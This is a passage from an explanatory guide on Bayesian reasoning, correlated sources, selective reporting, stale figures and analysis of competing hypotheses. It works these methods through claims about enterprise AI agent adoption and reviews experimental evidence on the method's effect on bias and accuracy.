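To use the formula, the manager raises the ratio for one report to the power of the effective number of reports. Three stories with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise her estimate from 30% to 59% if they were independent, to 49% at a correlation of 0.25 and to 44% at 0.5. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that this discount is exact when the reports are measurements whose errors follow a bell curve and are equally correlated. It is an approximation for yes-or-no claims by companies and journalists.

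She also needs a value for ρ, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives a way to estimate it. Its model assumes that all the sources are equally accurate, and that each copies the same leader with some probability and otherwise judges for itself. Two sources share the leader's error only if both copied, so the correlation between them is the square of the probability of copying. If each of three outlets has a 50% chance of having copied, ρ is 0.25 and together they are worth two independent sources. If each has a 90% chance, ρ is 0.81 and they are worth 1.15. Most people can guess how often a trade magazine reprints press releases more easily than they can guess a correlation.

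Asking several AI tools whether a claim is true raises the same problem, because the tools may have learned from the same pages. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 AI advisers that are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in twenty million questions. With a correlation of 0.5 (defined slightly differently from ρ), this happened about once in 66 questions, and the 14 matching answers would give the user no hint of the error.

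Bara tested this with a real language model. He had it read short memos about fictional companies and work out each company's revenue, then combined its reports as if they were independent. With one report per company, the 95% range contained the true revenue 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, it did so 26% of the time, because the range had narrowed far more than the evidence justified. With 16 reports on 16 separate memos, treating the reports as independent worked about as well as a method that accounted for shared memos.

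### Tracing reports to their origin

A grader cannot tell copies from independent reports by reading them. In Bara's example, two reports are each right 70% of the time, and both say yes to a question with even odds. The probability of yes is 70% if the second report copies the first, and 84.5% if it is independent. The wording is identical in both cases, so any rule that looks only at the words must be at least seven points off in one of them. Comparing the phrasing more cleverly doesn't solve this. In Bara's experiment, the output of a program that grouped reports by similarity changed a lot when he varied how alike the reports looked, but hardly at all when he quadrupled the number of memos behind them.

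The grader instead has to trace each report's citations back to whoever collected the data or made the claim. If a report cites nothing, its sample size, fieldwork dates or an odd mistake can reveal its origin. She records the origin of each report, assigns one ratio to each origin, and uses the formula only for reports she cannot trace. If a journalist has also seen the company's case records or interviewed its customers, that part of the story is separate evidence and gets its own ratio.

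For example, SnipVote's *Ringg’s AI agents resolve up to 65% of customer calls with OpenAI* (2026) contains two summaries, written by different AI models, of one story on OpenAI's website about its customer Ringg. Both repeat the 65% figure, and one also concludes that agents can now replace a significant number of human support staff. Someone who added both summaries to a file of evidence would have two entries for a single claim by OpenAI and Ringg, plus a conclusion about jobs that may have come only from the model.

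Tracing can miss connections between sources. Bara warns that two reports with different origins may still share an unrecorded cause, and that people who want to look independent can hide where they got their information. Pilditch and colleagues distinguish sources that share evidence, sources that talk to each other and sources that share a background. Genpact and Sinequa surveyed executives separately, but executives in both surveys may have learned from the same sales pitches to call a chatbot an agent. Both results would then be too high for the same reason, and their agreement would be weak support for either.

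Summaries are even harder to weigh. In another example from Pilditch and colleagues, a third friend, Danny, has listened to the two who predicted a storm and passes on only his own conclusion. The standard Bayesian model gives the same answer whether or not the two had used the same forecast, unless the modeler adds that difference by hand. A web page claim that "most surveys agree" agents are in wide use poses the same problem, and there is no good way to weigh it without opening the surveys.

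### Successes get announced, failures don't

The manager's 0.6 could be right even if nobody at the company lies. Suppose the agents resolve fewer than half of all cases, and the company uses them in nine product lines. In any given month, each line has an independent 10% chance of resolving more than half of its cases, perhaps because customers happened to ask easy questions. The chance that at least one line does so is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. The company can then accurately report that line's result and leave out the other eight.

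Tutova (2026) interviewed Tom Eggemeier for *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*. His company sells customer-service software and is betting on charging customers by outcome. The 90% is a maximum, so the average could be 85% or 40%. A company with a high average has good reason to publish it, so the "up to" wording is, if anything, slightly more likely from a company with a low one. The wording therefore weakens the figure as evidence that AI handles most of Zendesk's cases, and the likelihood ratio may not be far from 1. Such qualifiers also tend to disappear in retelling. *Fortune*'s browser-tab title for the same page gives the figure as "90%", without the "up to".

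Vendors also choose which customers to write about. *ServiceNow AI and Amazon Q Drive 41% Resolution Time Cuts* (Blake, 2026) takes its headline figure from a case study of one supply-chain software company that used ServiceNow's product. Its key points mention Amazon's tool in connection with another company, PwC. The case study may be good evidence that one customer closed its cases 41% faster, but it is close to worthless as evidence that customers typically do, because a vendor with thousands of customers will nearly always have one with a cut that large, whether the typical cut is 40% or 5%. Before using such a figure, a reader should ask how many customers the vendor could have chosen from.

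Readers seldom think of the customers they don't hear about. Enke (2020) studied how people form beliefs from selected information and found that many relied only on the information they saw. A good number of them did not seem to think of the missing information at all.

A company can reduce the problem by committing in advance to publish its resolution rate for all product lines every quarter, good or bad, which leaves it much less room to pick a flattering month. The manager might then lower the probability of a false announcement from 0.6 to 0.2, which raises the ratio to 4.5 and the posterior to 66%. The commitment gives the announcement more weight without itself being evidence of how good the agents are. The philosophical paper *Corroborative Evidence* reserves the word "corroboration" for this effect, where one piece of evidence strengthens another.

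### Figures that go out of date

A figure that was correct when researchers collected it can be out of date by the time someone cites it. If the share of companies with agents doubles every year, it grows by 68% in nine months, since 2 to the power of 0.75 is 1.68. If a survey correctly found 5% in January, the true share in October would be 8.4%. Citing 5% as the current figure in October would be an error larger than the margin that most surveys state.

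Part of this ageing happens before publication, because researchers may take months to analyse and release their data. DSIT's 2026 figure of about one British business in a hundred, for example, dates from spring 2025. If that share had doubled every year, it would be over three in a hundred by December 2026. Readers who counted from the publication date would correct too little for the figure's age.

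The grader should therefore date each figure by the middle of its fieldwork. McKinsey's latest results, for example, describe late May 2026, whatever the date on the report. If a publisher doesn't say when it collected the data, she can assume the data may be up to a year older than the report.

She should also widen the range as the figure ages, applying the slowest yearly change she finds credible to the bottom of the range and the fastest to the top. Suppose a survey found 5%, give or take one point, and she thinks yearly growth could be anywhere from nothing to a doubling. After nine months the range is 4% to 10%, and after eighteen it is 4% to 17%. If she thinks the share could fall, she has to lower the bottom as well.

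Large shares need to be projected by multiplying the odds, because multiplying the share itself can give a result above 100%. Among large organisations in McKinsey's survey, the share scaling agents went from 27% to 40% in about a year, so the odds grew by a factor of 1.8. If that continued, the share would be about 51% nine months after the latest fieldwork. Multiplying the share itself would give 54%, and more than 85% after two years, which is much less believable. Both methods are uncertain here because they estimate the trend from only two data points.

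Evidence about a single company ages too. Suppose the audit with the ratio of 8 is a year old, and there is a 25% chance that the company has since changed its agents so much that the audit no longer describes them. In that case the manager can learn nothing about today's agents from a favourable audit. Given her prior of 30%, she would expect 31% of audits of such companies to be favourable. Including this possibility in both halves of the ratio gives 0.68/0.15, or about 4.4, and her 84% drops to 74%.

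### Invented numbers and disagreeing analysts

These numbers are guesses. Nobody has counted how many companies with poor agents announce good results, so the 0.6 has no data behind it, and multiplying guesses to get 39% makes them look more reliable than they are. Pilditch and colleagues, who favour Bayesian methods, concede that the formula is only as good as the model people build with it. A director who sees "39%" in a spreadsheet may well forget that it came from guesses.

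But a reader who avoids numbers still gives the announcement some weight, and that weight is just as invented. Suppose another manager starts out 30% sure, reads the announcement and ends up about 70% sure. Her odds have risen from 0.43 to 2.33, a ratio of 5.4. If she agrees that a truthful company would make the announcement with probability 0.9, she must believe that a company with poor agents would make it only about one time in six. She might reject that assumption if she saw it written down, but without the calculation neither she nor her colleagues would know she had made it.

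Rounding and giving ranges help avoid false precision. "About 40%, and between 30% and 55% on other reasonable assumptions" reflects the uncertainty better than "39%". Words can also work if readers agree on what they mean. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes a "Probability Yardstick", a standard set of terms that British analysts use to state how likely something is. Over time, a team can replace some guesses with counts by recording which announcements proved true and scoring its own forecasts.

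Analysts who use explicit ratios will disagree, but often by less than it seems. The three analysts below all start at 30% but give the company's announcement different weights.

| Chance of a false announcement | Ratio | After the announcement | After the audit as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 1.1 | 32% | 79% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 56% | 91% |

If the manager will buy only when she is at least 70% sure, the analysts' disagreement doesn't affect the decision, because none of them would buy on the announcement alone and all of them would after a favourable audit. If she would buy at 50%, the decision depends on which analyst is right about how readily this company would announce a success it didn't have. The analysts could check whether its announcements from earlier years held up, or ask how it decides that a case is resolved. Either would be more useful than debating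 whether the ratio feels like 1.5 or 3.

Disagreement about the prior is harder to remove. Given the same announcement and audit, an analyst who started at 15% reaches 68% and one who started at 50% reaches 92%. More evidence would bring them closer, but until then the manager is better served by both numbers and the reasons for them than by a number in the middle. If she must have a single ratio from several analysts, she should multiply their ratios and take the root (the square root for two analysts, the cube root for three), because ratios combine by multiplication. Ratios of 1 and 4 then combine to 2, not 2.5. She should also ask what each analyst has read. If they all formed their views from the same vendor's case study, she should discount their agreement as she would that of three newspapers that ran the same press release.

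## Analysis of competing hypotheses, step by step

The manager in the last section weighed whether the company's claim was true or false, but a surprising figure often has four or five possible explanations. People tend to settle on one before they have thought of the others. Richards Heuer of the CIA devised analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for such problems. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986, describes the method in a chapter of the same name.

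Most analysts, Heuer writes, start with the answer they suspect is right and check whether the evidence fits it. If it does, they stop looking. But most of the same evidence usually fits other answers too. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Evidence that fits some hypotheses much better than others is called diagnostic, and an analyst who considers one hypothesis at a time can't tell which evidence is diagnostic. Few people can keep five hypotheses and twenty pieces of evidence in their heads, so Heuer has analysts write everything down in eight steps.

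1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably in a group whose members see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
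5. Take one hypothesis at a time and try to reject it.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and ask what would follow if they were wrong.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is, including the ones that lost.
8. Write down what future events would change the conclusion.

Analysts can use any marks, such as C for consistent and I for inconsistent, or pluses and minuses, with a double minus for a very strong objection. Heuer's sample matrix uses invented evidence on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement on the question is consistent with every hypothesis, because he might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

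In step 5, the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely one. Consistent evidence matters much less, because it is easy to list many facts that fit almost any reasonable hypothesis. Heuer calls this only a rough ranking and says the analyst should make the decision rather than defer to the matrix. He warns against dropping a hypothesis just because nothing supports it, since an opponent who hides his plans well may leave no evidence of them.

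Some items of evidence deserve more trust than others, so Heuer suggests optional scales for how important each item is and how easily someone could have faked it. Later versions of the method use such ratings to weight the count of inconsistencies. In software that the Palo Alto Research Center developed with Heuer, the analyst rates each item's credibility and relevance, and an inconsistency with a highly rated item counts for more. A team that already uses the Admiralty Code could use its credibility ratings here.

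### Four explanations for a 19-point drop

In the VentureBeat surveys mentioned earlier, the share of firms with agents that allowed or planned changes to live systems without human review fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Plumb concludes that this points to "a meaningful shift within the surveyed organizations", although she also notes that the two surveys drew on separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part. There are at least four possible explanations:

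- **Caution:** firms became less willing to let agents change live systems without review.
- **Respondents:** a different kind of person or firm answered in August.
- **Question:** the wording changed, or the base did (the group of which the figure is a percentage).
- **Chance:** nothing changed, and the samples were too small to give steady results.

Several of these could be true at once, so each one here means that it was the main cause.

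Chance is the easiest to test, because it needs only the sample sizes. August had 140 respondents, of whom 16% had no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. July had 108 in all, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026). If 16% of those also had no agents, the July base was about 91. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary between random samples, is then

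√(0.75 × 0.25/91 + 0.56 × 0.44/118) ≈ 0.064, or 6.4 points.

The 95% interval for the drop, about two standard errors either way, is 6 to 32 points. If nothing had changed, a gap of 19 points or more would appear about once in 200 pairs of surveys. The guess about the July base hardly matters, because the interval would include zero only if 25 or fewer of the 108 firms had agents.

The formula assumes random samples, but these samples were not random. It also assumes that someone picked this question before seeing the answers, but journalists write about the answers that changed. If VentureBeat had compared 20 unrelated questions, there would be a 9% probability that at least one showed a gap this large by chance.

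July could also have been an outlier and August a return to normal, but the June survey makes this less likely. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that 66% of 157 respondents in June already allowed unreviewed changes for low-risk agents or were building towards it. That appears to be a share of all respondents, including those without agents. The comparable figure for August is 47%, so the drop from June is also 19 points.

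These bases are easy to mix up. A reader who compared June's 66% with August's 56% would see a drop of only 10 points. But mixing up the bases for July and August could not have created the drop. If July's 75% had included firms without agents, the share among firms with agents would have been higher, and the true drop larger. The July figure probably excluded firms without agents, because 75% allowed or planned unreviewed changes and 20% expected to keep human approval. That leaves only 5% for everyone else, while 16% of the August sample had no agents.

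A change in wording is harder to rule out. *Enterprise AI Agents Move into Production* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026) cites a survey by the cloud consultancy Caylent in which only 2% of business leaders said that no level of safeguards would make it acceptable for agents to change live systems on their own. In VentureBeat's August survey, 42% of respondents with agents expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future. Caylent asked what firms would accept under certain conditions, and VentureBeat asked what they do or plan, so both results can be right. A much smaller difference in wording could move an answer by 19 points. VentureBeat had rebuilt its questionnaire for June, so it avoided comparisons with April and May in its report.

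Final decision-makers on AI purchases rose from 44% of the sample in July to 53% in August. Plumb mentions this as a possible complication, but a larger proportion of decision-makers would have raised the share of respondents who allowed or planned unreviewed changes, not lowered it. In July, 88% of decision-makers with agents allowed or planned such changes, which means that about 65% of the other respondents did. With August's mix and the same answers from each group, the July result would have been 77%, two points higher. Among decision-makers alone, the share dropped from 88% to 61%.

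The samples may still have differed in industry, company size or enthusiasm. Use of OpenAI's own tools for evaluating AI systems rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. If every respondent answered that question, the rise is more than four times its standard error. Few firms change their testing tools within a month, so the rise looks more like the result of surveying a different set of firms.

The case for caution starts from the fact that most of the drop was in plans, which are easy to shelve. Between June and August, the share of all respondents who already allowed unreviewed changes fell from 34% to 27%, while the share preparing to allow them fell from 33% to 20%. Outside evidence also supports caution. Welsh (2026), in *New report*, describes a survey of more than 2,500 technology leaders by Tricentis, which sells software-testing tools, and writes that fewer organisations now trust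 AI to make release decisions on its own. However, that survey dates from June, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay calling for slower AI development on 12 September, so neither can show what changed in August.

Heuer would also ask what evidence is missing. If firms had become more cautious, they would presumably plan to spend more on human review, but the share expecting it to be their fastest-growing area of reliability spending was 31% in July and 30% in August.

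### The matrix

Tricentis's survey is consistent with all four hypotheses, so step 4 removes it. Step 4 also removes Caylent's survey for the same reason: it shows that wording matters, but not that VentureBeat changed its own wording. The rest can be marked as follows.

| Evidence | Caution | Respondents | Question | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share allowing or planning unreviewed changes: 75%, then 56% | C | C | C | I |
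| Share expecting to keep human approval: 20%, then 42% | C | C | C | I |
| Share of decision-makers allowing or planning unreviewed changes: 88%, then 61% | C | I | C | I |
| Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools: 31%, then 59% | I | C | C | I |
| Human review as fastest-growing spending: 31%, then 30% | I | C | C | C |
| July's base seems to match August's | C | C | I | C |
| Only a month passed | I | C | C | C |
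| **Inconsistencies** | **3** | **1** | **1** | **4** |

Respondents and Question tie for first place, and Caution, the explanation in the headline, comes third.

Weighting the evidence breaks the tie. Suppose the analyst counts the 19-point drop and the jump in tool use double, because both are too large to blame on small samples. She halves the weight of the figures for decision-makers, which rest on only about 100 people over the two months, and of the answers on spending, which are guesses about the future. The totals become 0.5 for Respondents, 1 for Question, 3.5 for Caution and 5.5 for Chance. These totals rank the hypotheses but are not probabilities, so the analyst can't tell from them how much likelier Respondents is than Question.

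In step 6, she looks for marks that could be wrong. The mark against Respondents is weak because the decision-makers in August were different people from those in July, and the August group may have worked at warier firms. If she changes that mark to C, Respondents has no inconsistencies and is the sole leader even without weights.

In her report for step 7, she would name a change in respondents as the most likely cause and a change in wording as almost as likely, and add that the figures do not show any firm becoming more cautious. For step 8, she could watch whether the use of OpenAI's tools falls back towards 31% in later surveys, which would suggest that the August sample was unusual. A further drop in willingness from September on would be harder to interpret, because respondents might be reacting to Amodei's essay. The best test would be to ask the July respondents the same question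 again.

### The same problem with likelihood ratios

To use Bayes' rule, the analyst gives each hypothesis a prior and then estimates how probable each piece of evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Before she sees the August result, she might give a 50% prior to chance being the main cause of any difference between two monthly surveys. She gives Respondents 30%, since participants choose whether to take part, and Question and Caution 10% each, since questionnaires and company policies seldom change much in a month. These priors leave out the growing share of decision-makers, which should have pushed the figure up.

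| | Caution | Respondents | Question | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| A gap of 19 points or more | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| The jump in use of OpenAI's tools | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Level spending on human review | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| July's base seems to match August's | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Tricentis finds falling trust | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
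| **Posterior** | **6%** | **85%** | **8%** | **1%** |

She multiplies the numbers in each column and divides each product by the sum of all four products. She can also compare any two columns using likelihood ratios. The jump in tool use is six times as probable under Respondents as under Caution (0.3/0.05). The ratio is 1.25 for level spending and 0.625 for the Tricentis survey, and the other two items are equally probable under both hypotheses. Multiplying these ratios gives 4.7, so with prior odds of 3 to 1, Respondents ends up about 14 times as likely as Caution.

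The probabilities are guesses, apart from the 0.005 for Chance, which comes from the sampling calculation. If the analyst raises it to 9%, to allow for journalists choosing the most striking answer, Chance ends at 13% and Respondents at 74%. With equal priors of 25%, Respondents ends at 66%. The result depends most on whether she trusts the figure on OpenAI's tools. Without it, Respondents drops to 56% and Caution rises to 24%. Before relying on the result, she should find out how VentureBeat asked about tools in each month. In June it asked which platform firms *primarily* used, and 17% named OpenAI's. If the July survey asked the same question and the August one accepted several answers, the jump might reflect the new wording rather than new respondents.

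Both methods rank Respondents first, alone or in a tie, but the count doesn't show how much the conclusion depends on tool use. Removing the tool-use row takes one inconsistency each from Caution and Chance, and the order stays the same.

### What the count leaves out

The inconsistency count leaves out prior probabilities. Suppose someone suggests that a clerk swapped July's file of answers with one from another survey. This hypothesis would fit every row of the matrix, so it would win with no inconsistencies. With a prior of 1%, and generous likelihoods of 0.5 for each item except the matching base (0.8), its posterior probability would be about 11%. Heuer lets analysts list their assumptions as evidence, so someone could add a row for "such mix-ups are rare". But that row would count as one inconsistency whether mix-ups happen in one survey in ten or one in ten thousand. The row "only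 a month passed" has the same problem, since it is a reason to give Caution a low prior.

The marks also lose most of the information about how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis. The jump in tool use gets a C under both Respondents and Question, although the analyst thinks it three times as probable under Respondents. Step 4 removes the Tricentis survey because it fits all four hypotheses, but the survey still favours Caution by a ratio of 1.6. Four independent surveys like it would give a combined ratio of about 6.6.

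Heuer gives most weight to inconsistent evidence because people overrate support for what they already believe. That is a sensible correction, but in probability, support for one hypothesis and evidence against another are not separate. An item that is six times as probable under Respondents as under Caution supports Respondents exactly as much as it undermines Caution. An item strictly refutes a hypothesis only if it would be impossible under that hypothesis, and no item here is impossible under any of the hypotheses.

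Linked items cause a different error. In August, the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes, the share expecting to keep human approval and the 2% who were unsure add up to 100%. When the first share fell, the second almost had to rise, yet the matrix gives Chance an inconsistency for each. The figures for decision-makers come from the same answers. Merging the three rows cuts Chance from four inconsistencies to two and puts it ahead of Caution, which has three. That ranking is worse than the original, since a gap this large appears by chance only about once in 200 pairs of surveys. The double counting had been making up for the fact that a single "I" (inconsistent) doesn't show how improbable a result is.

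The analyst can use Bayes' rule to avoid this mistake, though the rule doesn't prevent it automatically, as the manager's three news stories showed. She asks how probable the second figure is given the first. Here that probability is close to 1 under every hypothesis, so the second figure doesn't change how likely each hypothesis is.

The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the hypotheses. Question covers both a change in wording and a change in base, and its only inconsistency concerns the base. If she splits it into Wording and Base, Wording has no inconsistencies. It then has a clear lead, where Question was tied for first, although no evidence has changed. In the Bayesian version, the two new hypotheses have to share Question's 10% prior. If the evidence on the base has a probability of 0.8 under Wording and 0.2 under Base, Wording ends at just under 7% and Base at under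 2%, which add up to the same 8% that Question had.

Both methods cover only the explanations someone has listed, so analysts will divide their confidence among those. Heuer cites research showing that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, which is why he starts by having a group list them. Adding a column for "something else", as is usually advised, helps less in the matrix than in the Bayesian table. Almost any evidence is consistent with an unnamed cause, so the column collects no inconsistencies in the matrix, whereas in the Bayesian table a low prior can at least keep its probability low.

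### The case for using it anyway

Defenders can answer that Heuer never meant the count to decide anything. If an analyst doesn't believe the matrix's answer, Heuer says she has left out something that influences her and should go back and add it. Someone who stops at the VentureBeat headline will probably never calculate that the growing share of decision-makers should have raised the figure. She would do so only if she had to fill in a column headed "Respondents."

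Heuer's example is India's 1998 nuclear tests, which surprised American intelligence. Analysts had reported no indication that India would test soon. With ACH, he argues, they would have had to consider the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations, and to ask whether they could expect to see any evidence if that were so. The example is a persuasive argument for asking that question, but it is weaker evidence that ACH works, because Heuer chose it after he knew what had happened.

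The matrix also records the reasoning behind the ranking. If Plumb disagreed with the ranking above, she could point to the cell where the decision-makers' answers count against Respondents and argue that it deserves a double minus. The disagreement would then be about how alike two groups of decision-makers were, which VentureBeat could settle by comparing their industries and company sizes. A paragraph that concluded "firms are probably not more cautious" would give her nothing so specific to dispute. A table of likelihoods leaves an equally good record, but it requires 24 numbers where the matrix requires 28 letters, and many people who would readily mark a cell "I" will refuse to write 0.05 in it.

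An analyst can combine the two. Heuer suggests, as an optional refinement, replacing the letter in each cell with the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. The Bayesian table uses the same probabilities, so she then needs only to add a row of priors, merge the linked items and multiply. For a less important claim, she could keep the letters, use the matrix to find the one or two items that separate the explanations, and spend her time checking those. In the VentureBeat case, that would mean asking for the July and August questionnaires and a breakdown of who answered.

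## What experiments found about analysis of competing hypotheses

The matrix led to a sensible answer in the VentureBeat case, but one example can't show whether people judge better with ACH than without it. In its 2009 handbook for analysts, the US government calls ACH "a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data. It cites no evidence for this, as Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*.

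Researchers have tested how ACH affects confirmation bias, accuracy and coherence. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Accuracy is how close someone's probabilities are to the right ones. Coherence means that the probabilities obey the rules of probability. For example, if exactly one of four explanations is true, their probabilities should add up to 100%. A person can do well on one outcome and badly on another. Someone who always gives four such explanations 25% each is coherent and favours none of them, but has learned nothing from the evidence.

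### Confirmation bias

Heuer designed ACH largely to reduce confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) tested whether it does, using 24 employees of a large research corporation, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. A longer report with the same title (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) had already described the experiment.

The participants judged what had caused an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The possible explanations were that the crew rammed the powder bags in too hard, that friction caused a spark, or that a gun captain planted a device. Participants received evidence by email in four rounds of 15 items, and after each round they divided 100 points among the explanations. The researchers chose the items so that ramming and sabotage looked likely at first, but friction had the least evidence against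 it by the end. Half the participants learned ACH from a tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read. The others filled one in only after they had finished.

The researchers measured bias as participants' tendency to rate new evidence as more favourable to the explanation they already preferred. They expressed it as a correlation, where 0 means no bias. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people with no analysis experience, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among the experienced analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

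The result for inexperienced people is the best evidence that ACH reduces confirmation bias, but it comes from comparing seven people with five. The researchers also treated each person's nine pairs of ratings as if they came from nine people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. ACH did not clearly help people change their minds either. The average score for friction rose from 22.9 to 31.6 points with ACH and fell from 30.2 to 28.5 without it, but this difference was not significant. Both groups still ranked ramming first.

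In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel looked for signs of bias in the written work of 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The researchers randomly assigned 25 analysts to take their organisation's half-day ACH course first and then use the method. The other 25 could work however they liked and took the course afterwards.

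In the ACH group, 20 analysts paid attention to which evidence was diagnostic, compared with 8 in the other group. But nearly everyone in both groups considered all four tribes, and most people in both groups added up the evidence for and against each one. Only five of the 25 ACH analysts followed Heuer's rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. Of the future signs they listed to watch for, 22 would have confirmed their conclusion and 19 would have contradicted it.

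The method may have had little bias to remove. In a later experiment, 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets chose between pairs of hypotheses, and their choices showed which evidence they relied on. About two-thirds weighed evidence both for and against the hypotheses, 19% relied only on evidence for them, and 15% relied only on evidence against them, as Heuer recommends. Those who weighed both were the most likely to change their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed.

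The same researchers tested the layout of the matrix on 161 students and staff at a British university. People who saw hypotheses as rows and evidence as columns were less likely to choose the answer that supporting evidence alone would suggest. Neither Heuer's layout, with hypotheses across the top, nor plain paragraphs had this benefit.

Some people who grade claims about AI agents work for companies that sell agents, which may bias them in a different way. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, studied whether the party that hires an expert influences the expert's judgment. The participants were 159 psychologists and psychology students who played expert witnesses. Each read a letter hiring them on behalf of the defence, the alleged victim or the court, and then a deliberately ambiguous file about an alleged case of child sexual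 abuse. The researchers told 86 of them to use ACH. The other 73 followed the usual German practice, which already requires experts to consider alternative explanations.

Participants rated how likely the allegation was to be true and chose the evidence they found most compelling. ACH had no significant effect on either. On a scale from −1 (all the chosen evidence favours the defence) to +1 (all of it favours the alleged victim), people hired by the defence scored 0.19 lower than people hired for the alleged victim. The gap was 0.23 with ACH and 0.14 without it, though this difference could be due to chance.

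The experiment was a demanding test of ACH, since the comparison group also weighed alternatives. An improvement would also have been hard to detect, because every group already favoured evidence for the defence, with average scores from −0.66 to −0.94. The researchers planned for 206 participants but could not find enough people with the necessary knowledge.

Karvetski and Mandel report that Whitesmith (2019) found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. Otzipka and Volbert write that confirmation bias can affect the scores people enter in the matrix. If it does, adding up the scores can't remove the bias.

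### Accuracy

The tribe task had a correct answer, so Mandel and colleagues could measure how accurate the same 50 analysts were. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 clues about the man, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. For example, he was under 40, as were 90% of the Conda and Dengo but only 10% of the Acanda and Bango. If the clues are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives the probabilities in the third column below. The last column counts the clues that fewer than half of a tribe's members would match, which is how someone using ACH might compare the tribes.

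| Tribe | Share of population | Probability after the clues | Inconsistent clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 5 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 5 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 7 |

The count ties the most likely tribe with the two least likely and ranks the second most likely last. Counting a clue double when only a tenth of the tribe would match it gives scores of 7, 7, 7 and 9, so the ranking stays the same. The count leaves out each tribe's share of the population, although the Dengo are nine times as common as the Acanda.

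The analysts' probabilities were off by an average of 26 points with ACH and 21 without it, compared with 33 for random numbers. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from an advantage of 2 points for ACH to a disadvantage of 11, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely. Dhami and colleagues found that nine of the 25 ACH analysts and eight of the others correctly chose the Conda as most likely, which is only slightly better than guessing. Twenty of the ACH analysts had ties in their rankings. Only three ACH analysts used the population shares, compared with 13 of the others.

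ACH did help analysts see which clues mattered. Their ratings of each clue's usefulness correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of it, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But ACH analysts who rated the clues well were no more accurate than those who rated them badly, whereas in the other group the better raters were more accurate. Mandel and colleagues speculate that filling in the matrix row by row helps people compare hypotheses on each clue, but the count then combines the clues badly. That is a reason to combine the matrix with likelihood ratios.

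There is little other evidence on accuracy. In an earlier experiment by Folker (1999), ACH helped intelligence analysts solve one problem but not another. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) asked mock analysts for probabilities before and after they used ACH, and found them no more accurate than a comparison group. Averages of several people's answers were more accurate before ACH than after.

### Coherence

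The four probabilities in the tribe task should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 154% without ACH and 177% with it. When the analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the totals were close to 100% in both groups. Psychologists have often found that people assign too much total probability when they judge several possibilities separately. The difference between 154% and 177% could be chance, but the experiment gave no sign that ACH corrects the problem.

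Karvetski and Mandel tested coherence with the graffiti cases described earlier, which included reports from informants. Some of the 227 participants filled in a weighted ACH matrix before giving their probabilities, and the others gave theirs straight away. The cases had no correct answer, so the researchers could not measure accuracy.

The groups with and without ACH did about equally well on most tests. The probabilities participants gave for a suspect being a gang member and for his being a street artist added up to between 113% and 121%, depending on the strength of the evidence. Participants then chose the hypothesis they had just rated more likely only 74% of the time. The six cases formed three mirror-image pairs, with "gang member" and "street artist" swapped, so a consistent person would have swapped her answers. Participants' answers differed from this by 22 points on average with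 ACH and 18 without it, a borderline statistically significant difference.

ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If a participant thinks an informant is right half the time, his reports should favour neither hypothesis. On average, ACH users marked such reports as favouring whatever the informant had said, with about a third of the weight of a report they considered certain. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin found in their own experiment that ACH users also tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. The three linked rows in the VentureBeat matrix caused the same double counting.

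### How independent the results are

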